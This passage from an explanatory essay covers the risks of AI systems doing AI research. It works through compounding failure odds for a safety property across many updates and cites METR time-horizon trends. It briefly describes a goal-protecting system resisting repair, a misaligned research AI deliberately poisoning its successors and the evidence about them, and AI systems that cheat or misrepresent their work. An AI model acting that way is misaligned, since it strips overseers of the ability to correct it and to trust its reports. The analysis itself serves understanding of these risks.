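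If the company relies on tests instead, a test good enough for one update can be far too weak for a long series of them, because small risks accumulate. Suppose that each update has a 99% chance of preserving some safety property, such as asking before spending money, and that the chances are independent. The probability that the property survives 50 updates is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 99.9% per update, the probability is about 95% after 50 updates and about 61% after 500.

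The risk over many steps depends heavily on whether failures at each step are independent. If the only risk were a flaw in the update method that either appears at once or never appears, 50 steps would be no riskier than one. Repairs would also lower the risk. If a version that had lost the property had a 20% chance of regaining it at the next step, the chance that the current version has it would never fall below about 95%, however many steps there were. But a system that protects its goal, as Omohundro expected, might resist the repair.

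Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system that does AI research could deliberately "poison" its successors, which would be worse than independent accidents. As people do less of the research themselves, they would also lose the practice they need to notice it. The figure of 99% per step would then be meaningless, because the system being tested would influence both the next version and the evidence about it.

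### AI research by AI in 2026

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26%. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

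Research requires ideas worth coding as well as the ability to code, and Chan and colleagues give mixed evidence on how well AI systems do research beyond coding. One automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. A workshop paper is also a much smaller advance than a discovery that makes the next model much better, and an intelligence explosion would require many such discoveries.

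Even superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much. Chan and colleagues point out that scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance with regulations all take time. People also have to choose to adopt new technology, and a sudden advance in AI research would not by itself persuade a village, for example, to replace its power supply.

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model can complete it 50% of the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every seven months. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems can now do AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, while in 2023 they could do only tasks that take experts seconds. They also cite tentative extrapolations that AI will be able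 to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

A steady doubling time corresponds to q = 1, which is very fast growth but not an explosion as the model defines it. Shorter doubling times would not prove that AI research was accelerating itself, because companies might just be spending far more on chips and staff.

People can sometimes forecast a trend like this accurately without foreseeing the discoveries behind it. Thorstad gives 3,500 transistors for the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion for those of 2022. Someone in 1972 who assumed that the number would double every two years would have predicted 117 billion, which is within 3% of the actual figure, without knowing how anyone would make transistors so small or what people would do with them. Similarly, if time horizons keep doubling every seven months, the battery company can estimate that next year's system will handle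 tasks about three times as long. But its engineers could not tell from that estimate whether the system will find a better electrolyte or a loophole in their specification.
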